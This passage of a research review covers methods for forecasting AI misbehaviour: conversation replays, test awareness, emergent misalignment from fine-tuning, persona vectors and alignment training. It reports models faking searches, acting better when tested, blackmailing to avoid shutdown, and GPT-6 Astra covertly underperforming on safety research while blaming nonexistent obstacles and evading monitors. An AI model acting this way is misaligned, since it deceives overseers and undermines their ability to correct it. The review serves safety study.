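The biggest surprise was the behavior in the last row of the table, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. This began with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that replays would have revealed it before that model's release. But for GPT-5.4, their forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

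To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so that changes in what users asked could not cause errors. Most of the largest errors remained, so they must have come from differences between the replay and the real service, such as how the tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, because engineers can make a replay more realistic but can't control what users will ask. But the evidence comes from successive versions of one product released within months of each other, and Williams and colleagues warn against relying on it when a new model can do something quite different.

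Predictions were less accurate when they were based on older, less representative conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Replaying WildChat still reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, even though the conversations predate that behaviour. The errors were much larger for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

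Agents are also harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses in coding tasks by OpenAI staff. At first, a model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model also had the original record, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

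OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety report published with the model) describes replaying recent GPT-5.4 conversations before release. But replays can't find very rare failures, and OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. For failures rarer than the limit, a developer still needs some form of extrapolation, and Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to go wrong and then correcting for the biased selection.

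### Models that recognise a test

All these forecasts assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, which would make its measured failure rate too low. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that this awareness has already influenced test results for current models. In one case, described in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card and quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but did not consider this strong evidence because the model so often said it was being tested.

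Replays largely avoid this problem. Williams and colleagues used three measures of awareness in GPT-5.2 to compare real conversations, replays and tests for scheming, meaning covert action against the wishes of the people in charge.

| Measure | Real conversations | Replays | Scheming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, calls the record a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% |
| The model's reasoning mentions being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
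| The model reasons about how it is overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

GPT-5.2 called real and replayed conversations tests at about the same rate, so it apparently could not tell them apart. But the other two measures rely on what the model writes in its reasoning, so they would miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it. The grader also uses that reasoning to detect some kinds of misbehaviour, such as presenting invented facts as true. If future models reason less openly, both the forecasts and the checks on them will become less reliable.

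The extreme-value method is more exposed to this problem, because Jones and colleagues used queries written by a language model, which the model being tested might recognise as artificial. If it is more careful with such queries, every measured p will be too low, and so will the forecast for a million real queries. More artificial queries would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

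## How fine-tuning changes behaviour beyond its examples

Replaying past conversations can forecast how a finished model will behave, but the forecast no longer applies once someone fine-tunes the model, which means training it further. Companies routinely fine-tune general models to suit their own work, and developers routinely do it to make models safer. A fine-tuned model usually learns to do what its examples show, but it is harder to predict what else will change. In the best-known case, the result surprised researchers, and they looked for regularities only afterwards.

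### Insecure code and harmful advice

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026, first released in February 2025), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests, as one would expect. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans and praising Nazi ideology. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is one whose behaviour goes against human values.

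On eight selected open-ended questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time. Another language model judged the answers.

Control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests. Those models complied but did not become broadly misaligned, whereas the insecure-code models mostly still refused such requests.

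Betley and colleagues suspect that the model generalises from the intent its examples imply. Giving flawed code to an unsuspecting user implies malice, while giving it to a teacher who asked for it does not. In the *Peer Review File*, one of *Nature*'s reviewers objected that the harmless wording of the teacher's request might be enough to suppress the effect, without the model inferring anything about intent. Both explanations fit the control experiment.

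In the paper's supplement, Betley and colleagues write that they know of nobody who had predicted this type of behaviour. A reviewer thought the surprise was overstated. Earlier work had found a single internal feature that controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the reviewer reasoned that damage done in one subject could easily spread to others. But a forecaster using that reasoning would have expected the insecure-code models to stop refusing harmful requests, and they mostly kept refusing.

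The reviewer also pointed out that on a second set of questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, every model except GPT-4o had misalignment rates of about 3% or less. Betley and colleagues replied by reporting much higher rates for GPT-4.1. They also argued that the exact size of the effect was not that important, since it varies with the model and the question. That is a fair defence of the discovery, but a developer deciding whether to release a fine-tuned model also needs to know the size of the effect.

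### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

Other training data soon produced the same effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Their small models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% for earlier small models. Betley and colleagues even produced the effect with lists of numbers. They instructed a model to be evil and had it continue number sequences, which made numbers such as 666 common. They then removed the instruction and trained another model on the lists.

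Nearly all of these datasets pair innocent requests with harmful answers. This pattern predicts fairly well whether an effect will appear, but predicts its size poorly. The table gives the share of misaligned answers in experiments by Chua and colleagues, which Betley and colleagues cited in their reply to the reviewers.

| Subject of the harmful advice | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 18% | 48% |
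| Law | 5% | 40% |
| Security | 14% | 51% |

Legal advice had the smallest effect on both models. But GPT-4.1's rate was eight times Qwen's for legal advice and less than three times Qwen's for medical advice, so multiplying one model's results by a single factor doesn't give the other's.

Larger models are generally more susceptible to misalignment from fine-tuning. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o-mini showed almost no misalignment and GPT-3.5 showed very little. Turner and colleagues found that misaligned answers became more common with size in the Qwen and Llama families but not in Gemma. They also found misalignment in a model with only half a billion parameters, so small models can become misaligned if the training data are potent enough. Someone who had tested only small models trained on insecure code would probably have concluded that such fine-tuning was safe.

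Different examples from the same dataset can cause different amounts of misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5% of the harmful data led to misalignment rates of up to 60%, while another 5% led to 20%. Mixing in good examples weakens the effect. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which at least 75% of the coding examples had to be insecure before misalignment appeared.

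Some kinds of bad behaviour spread less predictably. In one study that Betley and colleagues describe, a model trained to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. In another study, models that learned to cheat on harmless tasks did become broadly misaligned.

The format of the prompts also matters, both in training and in testing. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes experiments in which changing the format of the training prompts, but not their content, strongly affected how much misalignment the training caused. Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers when they asked the insecure-code models to respond in Python code, including from models that had seemed unaffected when asked ordinary questions. A fine-tuned model can also be misaligned only when a particular trigger word appears in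 the request, so a developer who tests it with ordinary questions may miss the misalignment.

A model that had only been pretrained also became misaligned after fine-tuning, so the safety training that most commercial models receive is not what makes them vulnerable. Its rate of misalignment is hard to compare with the other models' rates because the fine-tuned model answered everything in code. The researchers had to put their questions inside a programming task, where insecure code and a misaligned answer are sometimes hard to tell apart.

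*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that in most cases misalignment rose steadily as the loss on the training data fell, and that different learning schedules made little difference. Stopping training early is not a simple remedy, because in the models that Betley and colleagues followed through training, misalignment became noticeable after about 40 steps, while skill at the coding task was still improving.

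### A line from one subject to another

The most precise regularity so far connects a model's behaviour in the subject it was trained on with its behaviour in other subjects. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, under many different settings. Some of the training data contained unsafe advice and some contained sycophantic answers, which flatter the user. The results roughly follow

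Φ⁻¹(q) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the share of answers with the trait in the training subject, and q is the share in another subject. Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The intercept α and slope β are fitted constants. With the invented values α = −0.5 and β = 0.8, the formula gives:

| Unsafe answers about medicine (p) | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |
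|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers about home repairs (q) | 10% | 31% | 62% | 86% |

Each pair of subjects has its own line, which the five models mostly share. For all 14 pairs in the main analysis, the line explained at least 90% of the variation in the converted shares. Mukherjee and colleagues also fitted each line to all but one of the models and used it to predict the remaining model. In this harder test, the median share of variation explained was 94% for sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe advice.

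OLMo-3-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, was one of the worst exceptions. When the training data contained unsafe advice about extreme sports, OLMo's slope for medical questions was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models. A line fitted to those four would have greatly overstated how much OLMo's medical advice worsened as its sports advice worsened.

A developer who changes the learning rate or the length of training mostly moves the model along the line, so this reduces the unwanted spread only by weakening what the model learns in the training subject. For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers of the network gave a lower slope than training only the first three, in all ten pairs of subjects. The choice made no difference for sycophancy, which spread to other subjects almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained. They had no theory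 that predicted this difference between the traits, and only guessed afterwards that sycophancy generalises more easily.

To use the line, a developer first has to train the model and measure p, and also needs earlier results for the same two subjects. The method can therefore save some testing, but a developer can't use it to rule out a dataset before training or to estimate a figure for a subject that nobody has tested.

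### Forecasts made before training

Developers can get a warning before training a model by trying the data on other models first. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) strengthened 24 traits, one at a time, in three models and measured how much the other 23 changed, a side effect they call spillover. The next table shows how well various kinds of evidence predicted the spillover from fine-tuning. A rank correlation of 1 means the forecast put all the changes in the right order, and 0 means it ordered them no better than chance.

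| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| The same model, instructed to show the trait | 0.58 |
| The same model, trained for the trait by reinforcement learning | 0.42 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| Spillover in the opposite direction, from the second trait to the first | 0.18 |

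Instructing a model to show a trait requires no training, so 0.58 is a good result for so little effort. The low figure for human psychology also matters in practice, because expectations based on what a trait means in people can be the reverse of what fine-tuning does. In people, cooperativeness goes with kindness, but fine-tuning a model to be cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests and more inclined to punish.

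Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of the errors may come from chance differences between runs that no forecast could predict. They conclude that "generalization remains hard to predict".

Reading the training data carefully can work better than asking an AI model for its opinion. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assembled more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would significantly increase a particular kind of misbehaviour. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers held out the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the test, so a forecaster had to predict how a stronger model would respond to unfamiliar data.

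Their method starts with a language model that searches the dataset and writes a report on anything in it that might corrupt another model. It then uses the report to rate how consistently the data push towards a particular misbehaviour and how strongly they push towards misbehaviour of any kind. A logistic regression combines these ratings with the rate of that particular misbehaviour after earlier fine-tuning runs and its rate in the target model before fine-tuning. The regression relies mostly on the rating for misbehaviour of any kind, which fits the main finding about emergent misalignment, that the harm extends beyond the subject of the examples.

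The method scored 0.80 on discrimination, the chance of ranking two cases in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models that gave a probability directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to predict how training would affect them scored 0.45. An open model that the researchers trained for the task scored 0.68.

The method's advantage is more modest when measured by Brier score. The misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster who always gave 22% as the probability would score 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. The method did better, at 0.13. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four numbers and combined them itself, it ranked the cases by risk almost as well, with a discrimination of 0.79. But its probability estimates were poor, with a Brier score of 0.21, worse than always answering 22%.

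Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does in conversation. When they used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the resulting models did better on these questions in most cases. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was within the margin of error. They tested only fine-tuning on written answers, with datasets of 1,000 examples, so it is unknown whether the method works for reinforcement learning or much larger datasets.

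### Forecasts from a model's internal activity

Some forecasts use measurements from inside the model. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers can average the activations over answers that show a trait, such as unsafe advice, and subtract the average over answers that do not. The difference represents the trait as a direction in the space of possible activations. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues called such directions persona vectors in 2025. According to Betley and colleagues, adding or subtracting these vectors during training or use can raise or lower emergent misalignment.

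Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, applied a similar idea to the training data. They ran the original model on the examples it was going to learn from and averaged its activations into a single summary m for each layer. They then asked the model test questions while replacing its activations a with

a + c·m

where c sets the strength of the change. The model's answers under this influence served as a forecast of how it would answer after fine-tuning, for about a fifth of the computing cost. In one experiment, the training data carried a hidden preference for something they never mentioned, such as pandas. Searching the data for keywords revealed nothing, and neither did having GPT-4o read them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

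| Hidden preference | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but missed nearly all of the change, and the forecast for New York had the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues tried a range of values of c and used the best result as the prediction. A forecaster who did not know the outcome might have chosen a worse value, so even the close forecasts somewhat overstate how well the method predicts.

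The method also did not distinguish secure from insecure code. It predicted that Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers to about 45% of a set of hostile prompts after training on either dataset, up from 41% before training. The actual rates were 45% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code, which was supposed to be harmless.

Another internal measurement has the same weakness. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a measurement taken before fine-tuning correlated at about 0.79 with the changes fine-tuning produced. The correlation was as strong after 20 steps as after 375, which suggests that the model's initial state largely determines where the changes will occur. But the correlation was only somewhat weaker for the educational version of the insecure code, which does not make models broadly misaligned. The measurement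 therefore does little to help a forecaster tell a dangerous dataset from a safe one.

High correlations in this field need checking, because a single training stage with large changes can inflate them. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), predicted and observed changes in a model's traits over successive stages of training have a correlation of 0.999. Excluding the first stage, where the changes were large, lowers the correlation to 0.90, which is still high.

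All of these methods use partial knowledge of a model's internals. A persona vector can't be calculated from only the training data and the model's past answers, but calculating one doesn't require knowing how the network produces its activations or why adding a direction to them changes its answers. So far, access to a model's internals has not clearly led to better forecasts. Chen and colleagues' method, which works mainly from the data, can also be used on models whose activations outsiders cannot see. No one has compared it with Wang and colleagues' method on the same questions.

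### Alignment training that carries over

Developers cannot write a training example for every situation, so they also rely on good behaviour spreading beyond the examples. In 2025, Anthropic reported that leading models from several companies sometimes acted very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues looked for training that would prevent this. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three such dilemmas.

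| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples in the second row show the right behaviour in almost the same situation as the test, yet they helped little. The last set is much less like the test, because the AI gives advice instead of acting, but it worked as well as 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas. Most of the improvement came from the quality of the answers. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), misbehaviour rose to 19%.

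Training on similar good behaviour had different effects depending on whether the AI gave its reasons, much as training on identical insecure code had different effects depending on why the user wanted it. In both cases, someone who looked only at the actions in the examples would have predicted the effects badly.

Training on situations close to the test also made the test less informative, because a low blackmail rate no longer indicated generally good behaviour. The training lowered the rate without improving the model's behaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such dilemmas.

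Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations. The two accounts are compatible, because Lindsey was describing alignment training in general, while Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their data and reported which ones carried over. If most training carries over badly, a developer needs to know which training carries over well. Kutasov and colleagues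 found this out by experiment, and they call several of their results surprising.

Lindsey also announced in the update that the team would put less effort into explaining neural networks completely and more into safety work that could be useful within 18 months. A complete explanation would amount to full causal knowledge of a model, and has proved difficult to get. Tools that turn a model's internal activity into readable text have been more successful, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described a similar move by his team towards practical tasks that researchers can test on today's models.

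### A model that did worse at safety research

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes an unintended change in behaviour that appeared during training. Staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes dropped working solutions or blamed nonexistent obstacles when helping with safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, described as either safety research or capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. It did not disclose that it was doing less on the safety tasks.

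Earlier evidence gave forecasters reason not to expect the gap. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had almost no gap on the same comparison. OpenAI also reported in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the new model was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

Given this gap, the same model should complete about three eighths fewer items on similar coding tasks when the work is described as safety research. Because the tasks were matched, the description is probably a cause of the difference. Describing the same work as capabilities research should therefore recover most of the lost items, at least until the model can recognise the work's purpose from its content.

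The regularity does little to explain any single failure. Astra failed on about 90% of the items when they were described as safety work and 84% under the other description, so the description accounts for at most about one in 15 of the failures on safety work. A team that gave the model a few dozen tasks would probably not notice the gap. A tester would need about 500 independent items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. OpenAI's monitors, which look at what the model does and writes, also mostly missed the behaviour. A forecast based on replayed conversations would miss it too if its grader could not recognise it.

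How far the gap extends depends on its cause, which OpenAI did not find. The drop correlated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks a model could reasonably have refused some of the tasks openly, such as teaching models to evade monitors. If the doubts cause the drop, it should be large on tasks like these and small on safety research that nobody would object to. If the model has instead learned a broader habit of working less hard on anything labelled as safety, the drop should also appear on harmless projects. Testing more tasks of both kinds could help distinguish these explanations.

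The gap also grew during reinforcement learning, so OpenAI knows when to look for it. But OpenAI can't tell from this whether more reinforcement learning would widen the gap in another model, since Sol had also been through such training and had almost no gap. OpenAI will have to run the matched tasks again on each new model, because Astra's results are no more reliable for predicting its successors than Sol's were for predicting Astra.
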